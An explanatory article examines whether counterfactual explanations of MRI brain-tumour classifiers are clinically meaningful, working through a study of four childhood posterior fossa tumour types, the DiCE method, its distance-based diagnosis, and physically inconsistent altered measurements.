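# Are counterfactual explanations of MRI tumour classifiers clinically meaningful?

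## What a counterfactual explanation is and how its clinical meaning can be tested

A counterfactual explanation of an MRI tumour classifier shows how a patient's scan, or the measurements taken from it, would have to differ for the classifier to predict a different tumour type or no tumour. The classifier is a computer model that assigns each case to one of several classes, here mostly tumour types. Many such models output only a label and a probability, so a doctor who disagrees has little to examine. Counterfactual explanations are one attempt to fix this, and there are now many ways to produce them, but it is much less clear whether doctors can use them.

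Ependymoma and medulloblastoma can both grow in a child's posterior fossa, the space at the lower back of the skull that holds the cerebellum and the brainstem. They need different treatment, and a radiologist may be unable to tell them apart without a tissue sample. *Beyond Known Reality* (Tanyel, Ayvaz and Keserci, 2023) describes a hypothetical patient whose tumour is labelled an ependymoma by a classifier. The tumour's brightness is 1311 on FLAIR and 892 on contrast-enhanced T1, two types of MRI image. If those values were 648 and 1309.5 and every other measurement stayed the same, the classifier would label the tumour a medulloblastoma.

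That is the whole explanation, and a radiologist would probably want to know what 648 means.

### The search for a nearby case with another label

The method comes from debates about automated decisions and European data-protection law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted people to be able to understand and contest a refused loan, say, without anyone having to explain the inside of the model. Their example is an applicant who earns £30,000, fails to get the loan, and would have got it on £45,000. An ideal explanation of this form changes as few things as possible, by as little as possible, while everything else stays constant. They turn that into a search:

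$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

- $x$ is the original case, for instance the child's list of measurements, and $x'$ is the altered case that the search is looking for.
- $f_w$ is the classifier, with the weights $w$ that it learned in training, and $f_w(x')$ is its output for the altered case.
- $y'$ is the output wanted instead, for instance a high probability of medulloblastoma.
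- $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the two cases.
- $\lambda$ sets how much reaching the new output counts against staying close.

The search keeps the weights learned in training fixed and changes the patient's data. It starts from a random $x'$, then alternately lowers the sum and raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so one patient usually has several counterfactuals.

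The choice of $d$ can change the explanation, even for the same person and the same model. Wachter and colleagues show this with a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. They look for the changes that would bring one slightly above-average student down to an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search cuts the grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changes the exam score. When they divide each change by how much that variable typically varies between students, the grade average stays at 3.1 and the exam score drops from 39 to 34. MRI measurements can cause the same problem because their scales differ so much. In the child's case, FLAIR brightness is above a thousand, while another measurement, ADC, is about 1. On raw numbers, the search could double the ADC while adding almost nothing to the distance.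 Tanyel and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every measurement to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

### Altered measurements, altered images and heat maps

The child's case is an example of the first of two forms of counterfactual explanation. The classifier receives a short list of features, which are numbers computed from the scan. The explanation is a copy of that list with a few values changed, and it can be stated in one sentence.

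Other classifiers take the scan itself as input, so the explanation is a second scan. The search for it covers many more values. The brain volumes in *Bridging global context and local precision using a disagreement-based region specific ensemble*, a paper on outlining gliomas, measure 240 × 240 × 155 points, or nearly nine million numbers for each kind of image. With so many values, a search can flip the label through many changes that are each too small to see. Computer scientists call these changes adversarial perturbations, and Wachter and colleagues concede that they are mathematically the same as counterfactuals. Newer methods restrict what may change. *TACE* (2024), tested on brain MRI and mammograms, alters only the tumour region. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) generates an altered image and takes the difference from the original as the explanation.

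Both forms differ from the explanations that radiologists are more likely to have seen. A heat map is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the classifier. Feature-importance scores, such as those from the common method SHAP, show how much each measurement contributed to the prediction. For the child, a heat map might highlight the tumour and the scores might rank FLAIR brightness first, but neither would show that the FLAIR value has to fall by half for the label to change to medulloblastoma. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) accordingly gives counterfactuals a category of their own. The drawback is that a counterfactual contains something no scanner recorded, whereas a heat map is laid over a real scan.

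### What the MRI numbers measure

An MRI examination for a brain tumour uses several sequences, each showing tissue differently. *Imaging in Neuro-oncology* describes a 2015 consensus protocol, now widely used, that includes all the sequences below. The descriptions mostly follow *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*. The last column describes the hypothetical child's tumour.

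| Image | What it shows | Value in the child's tumour |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Anatomy; also bleeding and calcification | 473 |
| Contrast-enhanced T1 | Places where an injected contrast agent leaks through a damaged blood–brain barrier, typically active tumour | 892 |
| T2 | Water, and so swelling around the tumour and tumour that takes up no contrast agent | 1286 |
| FLAIR | Much the same as T2, but with the signal of the fluid around the brain suppressed | 1311 |
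| Diffusion-weighted | How freely water moves; tissue where it moves little looks bright | 1175 |
| ADC | The same movement, as a calculated number | 1.009 |

The apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) tends to be low in tumours packed with cells because water has less room to move in them, as *Computed Tomography and Magnetic Resonance Imaging Findings in Early Glioblastoma (e-GBM)* explains for gliomas.

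The last row differs from the other five because brightness on an ordinary MRI image has no unit. It depends on the scanner, its settings and the software, so the same tissue may have a value of 1311 on one machine and 400 on another. Duenweg, Bobholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of intensity normalization methods in prostate, brain, and breast cancer*, compared scans of 956 glioblastoma patients from three sites. Without correction, average brightness on T1, contrast-enhanced T1 and FLAIR failed a test of equivalence in every comparison between sites, between two manufacturers, and between weaker and stronger magnets.

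ADC escapes the problem by being a ratio in disguise. The scanner measures the signal twice or more, with different strengths of diffusion weighting, written $b$. The signal falls as $S_b = S_0\,e^{-b \cdot \mathrm{ADC}}$, which gives

$$\mathrm{ADC} = \frac{\ln(S_0 / S_b)}{b}$$

Any arbitrary factor that the scanner applies to both signals cancels, leaving a value in square millimetres per second. The child's value of 1.009 is in thousandths of that unit, close to the value of about 1.1 for pure water at 0 °C. At $b = 1000$, the stronger setting in the childhood study, a tumour with this value keeps about 36% of its original signal.

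In *Multi-institution longitudinal apparent diffusion coefficient measurements in a diffusion weighted imaging phantom*, Moore, Bull and colleagues (2025) tested how well ADC measurements hold up across hospitals. They scanned a test object with known ADC values on six scanners at four UK institutions, four times over 18 months. The 95% limits ran from about 8% too low to 9% too high. These conditions were favourable, because all six scanners had the same manufacturer and magnet strength, and a test object gives a cleaner signal than a patient does. An earlier study they cite, across manufacturers, had a figure of 18%. ADC maps also need to be saved properly. Duenweg and colleagues found that one site's maps were scaled inconsistently, with values from millions down to millionths.

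Even so, the difference between ADC and raw signal brightness matters when interpreting a counterfactual. To change the classification of the child's ependymoma to pilocytic astrocytoma, a third type of childhood tumour, the search raises ADC from 1.009 to 2, along with T2 and contrast-enhanced T1 brightness. A doubling of ADC is far larger than measurement error and would mean the same thing in another hospital. A fall in FLAIR brightness from 1311 to 648 can be interpreted only for the scanner and settings used in the study.

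One repair is to divide the tumour's brightness by that of normal-looking brain in the same image. Tanyel and colleagues also record this ratio (the child's tumour is 1.341 times as bright on FLAIR). It is closer to how radiologists describe tumours. For example, *Advanced MRI, Radiomics and Radiogenomics in Unravelling Incidental Glioma Grading* describes low-grade gliomas as dark on T1 and bright on T2 and FLAIR, meaning darker or brighter than the surrounding brain.

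### Plausible, faithful, causal

An explanation can agree with a doctor's expectations and still misrepresent the classifier. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what a clinician expects, and faithfulness is how closely it reflects what the classifier computed.

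Some chest X-ray models have learned to detect a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. An explanation that points to the drain is faithful but implausible. It is also very useful, because it exposes a model that will fail on untreated patients. An explanation that highlights the lung would be plausible but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues consider this case more worrying, because nobody can detect the problem by looking at the explanation. Some heat-map methods produce much the same picture even after researchers scramble the model's learned parameters.

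Anyone with access to the classifier can check a counterfactual by feeding the altered case back in and seeing whether the label changes, but a reader may still infer too much from it. The classifier uses ADC, because the child's counterfactual for pilocytic astrocytoma changes it. A reader who saw only the counterfactual for medulloblastoma, which changes FLAIR and contrast-enhanced T1 and leaves ADC alone, could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores ADC. Wachter and colleagues use race in the law-school model to make the general point that a counterfactual covers only some of the things a decision depends on, so an attribute that stays fixed may still have mattered. A generated scan may also differ from the original in ways that had no effect on the label, and a viewer cannot separate those differences from the change that caused the new label.

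Even a perfectly faithful counterfactual describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" may be true, but it is no evidence about star signs. Similarly, "with a FLAIR value of 648 the classifier would predict medulloblastoma" is a statement about the classifier. In the child, the tumour's tissue affects the brightness of the image, not the reverse, so a treatment that dimmed the FLAIR signal would not change the type of tumour.

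In their introduction, Tanyel and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use counterfactuals to tell patients what small changes would make them healthy again. One paragraph later, they acknowledge that a tumour's type cannot be altered. Their more defensible proposal is to use counterfactuals to find out which measurements distinguish two tumours.

Researchers in causal inference use the word "counterfactual" for a different calculation. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) summarises computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, which needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable produces the others. The calculation infers the background facts of the individual case, changes one variable in the equations, and works out the consequences. For the child, it could show what this scan would have looked like if the tumour had been a medulloblastoma. A classifier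 contains no such equations, but *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) argues that causal models can still help by ensuring that somebody could act on a suggested change.

### Four tests of clinical meaning

"Clinically meaningful" bundles together several claims that need different evidence. Four tests pull them apart.

1. The change truly flips the classifier. This is validity, and it is the cheapest to check. It can fail because the search trades the new label off against closeness and may stop short.

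2. The altered case could exist. In the law-school example, one early answer gave a student a grade average of 8.4 where the real one was 2.7, and others set race, coded 0 or 1, to fractions and negative numbers. The label changed as requested, for people who could not exist. For a tumour, the matching question is whether any patient could have that combination of measurements, or that scan.

3. A clinician can see or measure the change and link it to a known sign, meaning a finding that radiologists recognise and use in diagnosis. A doubled ADC has a fair chance here. Invisible noise spread over nine million points has none, and a raw brightness value needs translation first.

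4. Seeing the explanation improves decisions. Only an experiment can settle this, usually a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the aid. The result can go the wrong way. Durak and colleagues warn that explanations sometimes strengthen misplaced trust in an AI system, so an aid that doctors like may leave them more willing to accept its mistakes.

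## A study that altered MRI measurements of four childhood brain tumours

The example of the child whose FLAIR value would have to fall from 1311 to 648 comes from *Beyond Known Reality*, which Tanyel and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in February 2025. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply counterfactuals to posterior fossa tumours. They want to find out which measurements separate two types of tumour, and to provisionally diagnose children who have had an MRI but no biopsy.

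### Eighteen numbers for each child

The study covers 112 children: 42 with medulloblastoma, 34 with brainstem glioma, 25 with pilocytic astrocytoma and 11 with ependymoma. There were 68 boys and 44 girls, with a mean age of six and a half, according to a companion study of the same group, *Deciphering Machine Learning Decisions to Distinguish between Posterior Fossa Tumor Types* (Tanyel, Nadarajan and colleagues, 2023). Surgery or biopsy confirmed every diagnosis except those of brainstem glioma, which rest on full agreement between neuroradiologists and neurosurgeons. For almost a third of the children, the classifier is therefore trained to reproduce a judgement that doctors had probably made largely from MRI.

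All the images came from one 1.5-tesla Philips scanner. For each child, radiologists found the slice where the tumour was widest. Two of them, each with more than ten years' experience, agreed on an outline around the tumour and another around normal-looking brain tissue. For each of the six kinds of image described earlier, this gave one number for the tumour, one for the normal-looking tissue, and the tumour-to-tissue ratio.

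The classifier receives only these 18 numbers for each child. Its counterfactuals can therefore only describe a tumour as brighter, darker, or more or less permeable to moving water. They cannot mention where the tumour sits, how it affects the tissue around it, or whether it contains cysts or calcium, all of which radiologists also consider, as the companion study points out.

### The classifier behind the explanations

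Before training, the researchers set aside 17 medulloblastomas and 9 brainstem gliomas, partly to help the counterfactual search converge. This left 25 children with each of the three more common tumours and all 11 with ependymoma, 86 in total. They compared nine kinds of model, training each on 55% of the children and testing it on the other 45%, with five random splits.

The researchers chose logistic regression, one of the simplest models, for the counterfactuals. It gives each tumour type a score, a weighted sum of the child's measurements, and converts the scores into probabilities. In the companion study, logistic regression was best at telling apart most pairs of tumour types, but a random forest (which combines many decision trees) was best at separating all four at once.

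An earlier version of *Beyond Known Reality* reports an F1 score of 71.28% for the logistic regression, with a standard deviation of 5.62 points across the splits. F1 combines precision, the share of cases given a label that really have that tumour, with recall, the share of cases of that tumour that the model finds. The reported score is an equally weighted average over the four tumour types, so the 11 ependymomas count as much as the 25 medulloblastomas. Each test set holds about five ependymomas, so missing one lowers recall for that type by about 20 points.

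The pair in the example, medulloblastoma and ependymoma, is also hard for classifiers to tell apart. When the companion study trained models on two tumour types at a time, a random forest scored about 65% on this pair, compared with about 94% on medulloblastoma and pilocytic astrocytoma. Logistic regression did better on the harder pair, but Tanyel and colleagues still call it the most challenging of the six. A radiologist who cannot choose between these two tumours would therefore be consulting a classifier that also struggles with the same distinction.

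### How DiCE builds a counterfactual

The authors generated their counterfactuals with DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, a free software library. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the search by Wachter and colleagues so that it returns several altered cases at once:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}\big(f(c_i),y\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\det(K)$$

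Here $x$ is the original child, $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the $k$ altered copies, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the target tumour type. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count. Mothilal and colleagues chose 0.5 and 1 after trying different values.

The first term pushes each copy towards the target type. It is a hinge loss:

$$\text{yloss}=\max\big(0,\ 1-z\cdot\text{logit}(f(c))\big)$$

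The logit is the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability, and $z$ is 1 when the altered copy should be given the class and −1 when it should not. If the target is medulloblastoma, a copy with a score of −2 has a penalty of 3, and a copy with a score of 0, which means even odds, has a penalty of 1. There is no penalty for scores of 1 or more, which correspond to probabilities of about 73% or more. The squared loss in the original method keeps falling as the output approaches an exact target such as 100%. Mothilal and colleagues wanted to avoid that because pushing a case to certainty changes it more than the new label requires.

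The second term penalises distance from the original. As in the law-school example, DiCE divides the change in each measurement by how much that measurement typically varies in the training data (its median absolute deviation) and averages the results.

The third term rewards variety among the copies. $K$ is a table with one row and one column per copy, and its entries are $K_{ij}=1/(1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j))$, so two similar copies have an entry close to 1. With only two copies at distance $d$ from each other, the determinant works out as

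$$\det(K)=1-\frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

which is 0 for identical copies, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 for copies far apart. Because the term has a minus sign, the search gains by spreading the copies out.

Varied counterfactuals help a rejected loan applicant, who can choose the easiest change to make. Nobody can act on a counterfactual tumour, so variety here mostly shows that altering different measurements could have changed the label. A drawback is that varied counterfactuals can be less similar to the original case. In experiments on income, loan and bail data, Mothilal and colleagues found that their diverse counterfactuals were further from the original case than those from methods that ignored diversity.

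After the search, DiCE resets small changes to their original values as long as the classifier still gives the new label, which shortens the list of altered measurements. The user can also lock features so that the search cannot change them. Tanyel and colleagues locked all six normal-tissue values because they reasoned that a tumour's brightness has meaning only relative to these values. The classifier was trained on them, so they may well influence its output, but they can never appear among the changes in an explanation. The search can still change a tumour's brightness without changing the matching ratio, which can produce combinations that no patient could have.

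### Which search produced the numbers

The study probably did not minimise this formula. Its logistic regression came from scikit-learn, a standard Python library. For scikit-learn models, InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* lists random, genetic and tree-based searches. Direct minimisation of the formula applies to models built in deep-learning libraries such as TensorFlow. Tanyel and colleagues give the formula but do not name the search they used. Their remark that some features keep changing "even in random selections" suggests it was a random search.

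The library's code, InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_random*, shows how the random search works. By default, it makes 1,000 copies of the patient's measurements. In each copy, it picks one measurement at random and replaces it with a random value from the range seen in the training data. It keeps the copies to which the classifier now gives the target label, normally with a probability of at least 50%. Then it changes another randomly picked measurement in every copy and checks again. After at least two rounds, it stops once it has enough copies with the target label.

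If the search finds more cases that flip the label than the user asked for, the code picks among them at random instead of choosing the closest. So if the study used this search, its counterfactuals are cases that happened to flip the label, with small leftover changes removed, and a closer case may often have existed. This may not matter much for an explanation that shows what could change the label, but it matters a lot if the size of the change is used as a diagnosis.

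### The smallest distance as a diagnosis

Tanyel and colleagues imagine a child whose tumour type is unknown. DiCE alters the child's measurements four times, once towards each tumour type, and they take the type that requires the least change as the diagnosis. In their example, the radiologist hesitates between medulloblastoma and ependymoma, and the tumour is actually an ependymoma.

| Target type | Changes to the child's measurements | Distance |
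|---|---|---|
| Ependymoma | T2 from 1286 to 1423.2 | 0.350 |
| Medulloblastoma | FLAIR from 1311 to 648; contrast-enhanced T1 from 892 to 1309.5 | 2.985 |
| Pilocytic astrocytoma | T2 from 1286 to 2290.2; ADC from 1.009 to 2; contrast-enhanced T1 from 892 to 1492.5 | 4.031 |
| Brainstem glioma | Diffusion-weighted from 1175 to 544.23; ADC from 1.009 to 2; contrast-enhanced T1 ratio from 1.595 to 0.781 | 4.082 |

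Ependymoma wins by a wide margin. To put the changes on one scale, the authors standardise each value with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then take the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \text{Distance}=\sqrt{\sum_{j}\big(z_j^{\text{altered}}-z_j^{\text{original}}\big)^2}$$

The mean and standard deviation used to train the classifier came from the patients, but those used for the distances seem to come from somewhere else. The published figures can be reproduced exactly if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are calculated from just five numbers: the child's own value and the value in each of the four counterfactuals. For T2 these are 1286, 1286, 1423.2, 2290.2 and 1286, with a mean of 1514.3 and a standard deviation of 391.6. The child's value of 1286 then becomes −0.583 and the ependymoma counterfactual's value of 1423.2 becomes −0.233, which gives the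 published difference of 0.350.

Medulloblastoma takes two measurements. The five FLAIR values are 1311 four times and 648 once, with a standard deviation of 265.2, so the drop of 663 counts as 2.5. The five contrast-enhanced T1 values have a standard deviation of 256.0, so the rise of 417.5 counts as 1.631. Together they give

$$\sqrt{2.5^2+1.631^2}=2.985$$

The 2.5 would be the same however far FLAIR fell. If a measurement changes by $d$ in one counterfactual and stays the same in the other three, the standard deviation of the five values (the original and the four counterfactuals) is $0.4d$, and $d/0.4d$ is always 2.5. If the search had lowered FLAIR only from 1311 to 1310, that part of the distance would still have been 2.5.

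The brainstem glioma figure is even less informative. Two of its three changes occur in no other counterfactual and contribute 2.5 each. The third, a rise in ADC to exactly 2, also occurs in the astrocytoma counterfactual, and a change shared like this always contributes 2.041. The published 4.082 follows from these three constants, so it doesn't depend on the sizes of the changes.

The child's distance to ependymoma is small because the astrocytoma counterfactual raised T2 by about 1,000, which inflated the standard deviation and made the ependymoma counterfactual's rise of 137 seem small. If the astrocytoma counterfactual had left T2 unchanged, the distance to ependymoma would have been 2.5 instead of 0.350. Ependymoma would still have been the closest tumour type, but only just ahead of medulloblastoma at 2.985.

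### Three more patients

Something like this happened to the medulloblastoma patient, who has the narrowest margin of the four patients Tanyel and colleagues present, with a distance of 2.5 to medulloblastoma and 2.948 to ependymoma. The February 2025 revision gives only the standardised values, but the earlier version also gives the raw ones, which show that the 2.5 comes from a single change, in the FLAIR ratio, from 1.141 to 0.742. No other counterfactual for this child changes that ratio, so the distance could only have been 2.5.

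The raw measurements support medulloblastoma more strongly than the distances do. Reaching ependymoma means more than doubling both the tumour's FLAIR brightness, from 1107 to 2493, and its ADC ratio, from 0.87 to 2.316, whereas reaching medulloblastoma means lowering the FLAIR ratio by about a third. The diagnosis may well be sensible, but the gap between distances of 2.5 and 2.948 doesn't show how confident to be in it.

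The table below gives the distances for all four patients, with the number of altered measurements in brackets.

| True type | To medulloblastoma | To ependymoma | To pilocytic astrocytoma | To brainstem glioma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medulloblastoma | 2.5 (1) | 2.948 (2) | 3.319 (2) | 3.337 (2) |
| Ependymoma | 2.985 (2) | 0.350 (1) | 4.031 (3) | 4.082 (3) |
| Pilocytic astrocytoma | 4.588 (4) | 4.955 (5) | 1.252 (1) | 3.157 (2) |
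| Brainstem glioma | 6.109 (9) | 4.627 (4) | 2.574 (2) | 1.853 (1) |

All four diagnoses are correct. Counting the altered measurements and ignoring the distances would give the same diagnoses, since the true type needs one change in every row and the other types need at least two. This rule is cruder than the one described in the paper, and it seems to account for most of the correct results.

A more basic puzzle is that the table shows an ependymoma needing changes to become an ependymoma. If the classifier already gives the child that label, the nearest case with the label is the child itself, at a distance of zero. An exact search would then always agree with the classifier, and the distance would add nothing to the diagnosis. The non-zero values could arise because the library requires a more confident prediction than the classifier first made, or because random search alters measurements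 first and checks the label afterwards.

Some of these changes look arbitrary. The medulloblastoma patient's classification stays the same when the FLAIR ratio drops from 1.141 to 0.742, as does the brainstem glioma patient's when the ratio drops from 1.189 to 0.752. Radiologists seem unlikely to learn much about either tumour from these changes.

The only evidence that this diagnostic method is accurate also comes from four patients. Tanyel and colleagues write that performance "significantly exceeds the baseline scores" when they leave only a few patients out of the training data, but they report no error rate for diagnosis by distance. The F1 score of about 71% is for the ordinary classifier, and the higher scores in the paper come from a separate experiment that adds counterfactuals to the training data. All four diagnoses were correct, but with so few patients the exact 95% confidence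 interval for accuracy extends down to 40%. Tanyel and colleagues suggest that the approach could reduce the need for invasive procedures such as tissue sampling, but showing this would require testing it on many more children and counting the mistakes for each tumour type.

### Which measurements changed most often

The other use of the counterfactuals is to find out what distinguishes two types of tumour, and it relies on many patients instead of one. For each target type, the authors generated five counterfactuals per child, or 125 for each of the three groups of 25 children and 55 for the 11 children with ependymomas. They then counted how often each measurement changed. The library's documentation recommends much the same count as a measure of feature importance, because a feature that often has to change is probably one the model depends on.

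To turn a medulloblastoma into an ependymoma, the search most often changed the tumour's FLAIR brightness (71 of 125 counterfactuals), followed by ADC (33), the ADC ratio (29), the diffusion-weighted ratio (18) and the FLAIR ratio (17). Of the measurements it could change, it changed T2 brightness least often (3). The counts across all measurements total 218, so a typical counterfactual altered one or two, few enough for a clinician to take in. The six normal-tissue values never changed, but only because the study held them fixed.

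In the opposite direction the ranking changes. From ependymoma to medulloblastoma, contrast-enhanced T1 brightness leads with 18 of 55, ahead of the FLAIR ratio with 16 and FLAIR brightness with 13. ADC is not among the top three. The other pairs show similar shifts:

| Pair | Most changed in one direction | Most changed in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Medulloblastoma and ependymoma | To ependymoma: FLAIR 71, ADC 33, ADC ratio 29 (of 125) | To medulloblastoma: contrast-enhanced T1 18, FLAIR ratio 16, FLAIR 13 (of 55) |
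| Medulloblastoma and astrocytoma | To astrocytoma: T2 ratio 87, T2 55, ADC 43 (of 125) | To medulloblastoma: ADC ratio 91, FLAIR ratio 88, ADC 76 (of 125) |
| Medulloblastoma and brainstem glioma | To glioma: T2 64, ADC 52, contrast-enhanced T1 ratio 43 (of 125) | To medulloblastoma: FLAIR ratio 85, ADC 71, ADC ratio 71 (of 125) |
| Ependymoma and astrocytoma | To astrocytoma: T2 34, T2 ratio 26, ADC 19 (of 55) | To ependymoma: T2 ratio 95, T2 81, contrast-enhanced T1 45 (of 125) |
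| Ependymoma and brainstem glioma | To glioma: ADC 22, diffusion-weighted ratio 16, contrast-enhanced T1 ratio 15 (of 55) | To ependymoma: contrast-enhanced T1 ratio 90, T1 50, diffusion-weighted ratio 48 (of 125) |
| Astrocytoma and brainstem glioma | To glioma: T2 ratio 95, contrast-enhanced T1 66, contrast-enhanced T1 ratio 54 (of 125) | To astrocytoma: contrast-enhanced T1 ratio 53, contrast-enhanced T1 48, T2 ratio 32 (of 125) |

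If the counts measured what distinguishes two tumours, the direction should hardly matter. This is clearest for logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary between any two types and gives each measurement one fixed weight, whichever side the child starts from. The differences must therefore have other causes. A group may start close to the edge of the permitted range for one measurement, with little room to move further. The classifier may also assign the altered measurements to one of the other two tumour types, and random sampling adds noise. In addition, the 55 ependymoma counterfactuals come from only 11 children, five for each child, so they are not independent observations.

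For a model this simple, the weights would be a more direct way to answer the question. The weight on FLAIR for ependymoma minus the weight on FLAIR for medulloblastoma measures how strongly FLAIR shifts the classifier from one label to the other. Counterfactuals add information about an individual patient because they depend on that patient's starting measurements, but much of this information is lost when the authors pool the counterfactuals into counts.

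The top-ranked change is also awkward for clinical use, because the search altered raw FLAIR brightness 71 times and the more portable FLAIR ratio only 17 times. In the companion study, the FLAIR ratio was the most important feature for separating medulloblastoma from ependymoma in both a random forest and another tree-based model. Both studies used data from the same children and found FLAIR important, but whether raw brightness or the ratio ranks higher depends on the model and the method of explanation.

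### Agreement with clinical studies

Tanyel and colleagues write that the changed features "align with expected outcomes from clinical studies". They describe FLAIR and ADC as separating medulloblastoma from ependymoma, T2 and ADC as separating medulloblastoma from astrocytoma, and chiefly ADC and the contrast-enhanced T1 ratio as separating ependymoma from brainstem glioma. This is plausible and could be checked against published evidence on radiological signs, but their comparison is informal. They did not list in advance which measurements should change for each pair, or report how often the counterfactuals matched the clinical studies. Because all four or five kinds of image carry some information about these tumours, a top-three list will nearly always contain something that an earlier clinical study has mentioned.

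The companion study analyses the same 112 children, so it isn't independent confirmation either. It cites earlier clinical work and has radiologists among its authors, but agreement between the two papers mostly shows that two analyses of one dataset found similar patterns.

No clinician rated the counterfactuals. Radiologists outlined the tumours and helped to diagnose the brainstem gliomas, but the researchers did not ask them whether a FLAIR value of 648 made sense or whether seeing it would have changed a diagnosis. The paper's example of a radiologist hesitating between two tumours is hypothetical. The researchers nevertheless propose adding the method to the radiologist's workflow as decision support, and leave the evaluation of its real-world performance to further research.

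## Whether the altered measurements describe a possible patient

A logistic regression will label any list of 18 numbers, including lists that no scanner could have produced, so flipping the label doesn't show that a counterfactual could describe a real child. Tanyel and colleagues write that counterfactuals that "disrupt feature associations" are impractical, but they did not check their own counterfactuals for this. The ratio and diffusion calculations that follow are not in their paper and use only its published values.

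### Tumour brightness and its ratio to normal tissue

Each ratio $r$ is the tumour's value $t$ divided by the value $n$ in normal-looking tissue, so any two of these numbers determine the third. The child's tumour has a FLAIR brightness of 1311 and a FLAIR ratio of 1.341, so $n$ must be about 978. The study locked $n$, so when the medulloblastoma counterfactual lowers the tumour's brightness to 648, the ratio has to fall to 648/978, or 0.66. The counterfactual instead leaves it at 1.341, which would make the tumour a third brighter than normal tissue, while a brightness of 648 would make it a third darker.

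The other changes have the same problem:

| Target type | Altered value | Linked value in the counterfactual | Linked value that the change implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ependymoma | T2 to 1423.2 | T2 ratio 1.529 | 1.69 |
| Medulloblastoma | FLAIR to 648 | FLAIR ratio 1.341 | 0.66 |
| Medulloblastoma | Contrast-enhanced T1 to 1309.5 | Contrast-enhanced T1 ratio 1.595 | 2.34 |
| Pilocytic astrocytoma | T2 to 2290.2 | T2 ratio 1.529 | 2.72 |
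| Pilocytic astrocytoma | ADC to 2 | ADC ratio 1.771 | 3.51 |
| Pilocytic astrocytoma | Contrast-enhanced T1 to 1492.5 | Contrast-enhanced T1 ratio 1.595 | 2.67 |
| Brainstem glioma | Diffusion-weighted to 544.23 | Diffusion-weighted ratio 1.088 | 0.50 |
| Brainstem glioma | ADC to 2 | ADC ratio 1.771 | 3.51 |
| Brainstem glioma | Contrast-enhanced T1 ratio to 0.781 | Contrast-enhanced T1 892 | 437 |

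The ADC rows are slightly less certain because the radiologists measured ADC in two programs, and the ratio may come from a different program than the tumour value. Still, doubling the tumour's ADC should roughly double the ratio.

The example child's case is typical. Tanyel and colleagues list four counterfactuals for each of four patients, and 15 of these 16 change a tumour value or its ratio without changing the other. The exception, which changes the medulloblastoma patient's classification to brainstem glioma, moves ADC and its ratio together. For the brainstem glioma patient, the counterfactual for medulloblastoma raises the tumour's T1 brightness and lowers its T1 ratio, which is impossible if the normal tissue stays the same.

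The inconsistency also affects what the explanation tells a reader about the classifier. When a tumour value changes by $\Delta t$ and its ratio moves with it, the classifier's weighted score for one tumour type against another changes by

$$\left(\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t}+\frac{w_r}{n\,\sigma_r}\right)\Delta t$$

where $w_t$ and $w_r$ are the weights on the tumour value and the ratio, and $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_r$ are their standard deviations among the training patients. The published counterfactuals include only the first term. If the two weights have the same sign, a smaller fall in FLAIR would have been enough to reach medulloblastoma. If they have opposite signs, a child whose FLAIR brightness really fell to 648 might not get that label at all. So 648 doesn't answer the question a radiologist would ask, which is how dark the tumour would have to be.

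Tanyel and colleagues knew about the dependence. They mention it as a complication in calculating distances, and in the companion study they call the ratio "mathematically dependent" on the tumour value. They adjusted the distance calculation for it but still allowed the search to produce values that violate it.

### Water movement and the diffusion-weighted image

The signal equation behind ADC, $S_b=S_0\,e^{-b\cdot\mathrm{ADC}}$, also ties it to diffusion-weighted brightness ($S_0$ is the signal without diffusion weighting). The astrocytoma counterfactual raises the child's ADC from 1.009 to 2. At $b=1000$, and with $S_0$ unchanged, the new signal divided by the old one is

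$$\frac{S_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{old}}}=e^{-(2-1.009)}\approx 0.37$$

The diffusion-weighted brightness should therefore drop by about 63%, from 1175 to about 436. The counterfactual leaves it at 1175.

$S_0$ could change, though. It depends on the density of hydrogen nuclei in the tissue and on the tissue's T1 and T2 properties, according to *Apparent diffusion coefficient for molecular subtyping of non-gadolinium-enhancing WHO grade II/III glioma*. Tissue that is bright on T2 can stay bright on a diffusion-weighted image even where water moves freely, which *Diffusion-Weighted MRI for the Assessment of Liver Fibrosis* calls "T2 shine-through". The astrocytoma counterfactual raises T2 brightness by 78%. If $S_0$ rose by the same proportion, which is only a rough guess because the two images use different scanner timings, the diffusion-weighted brightness would still fall by about a third,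 to 777. For it to stay at 1175, $S_0$ would have to be 2.7 times as high.

The brainstem glioma counterfactual is more plausible. It also raises ADC to 2, but lowers the diffusion-weighted brightness to 544, which requires $S_0$ to rise by only 25%. A rise of that size could occur in a real tumour, though the counterfactual's ratios are still wrong.

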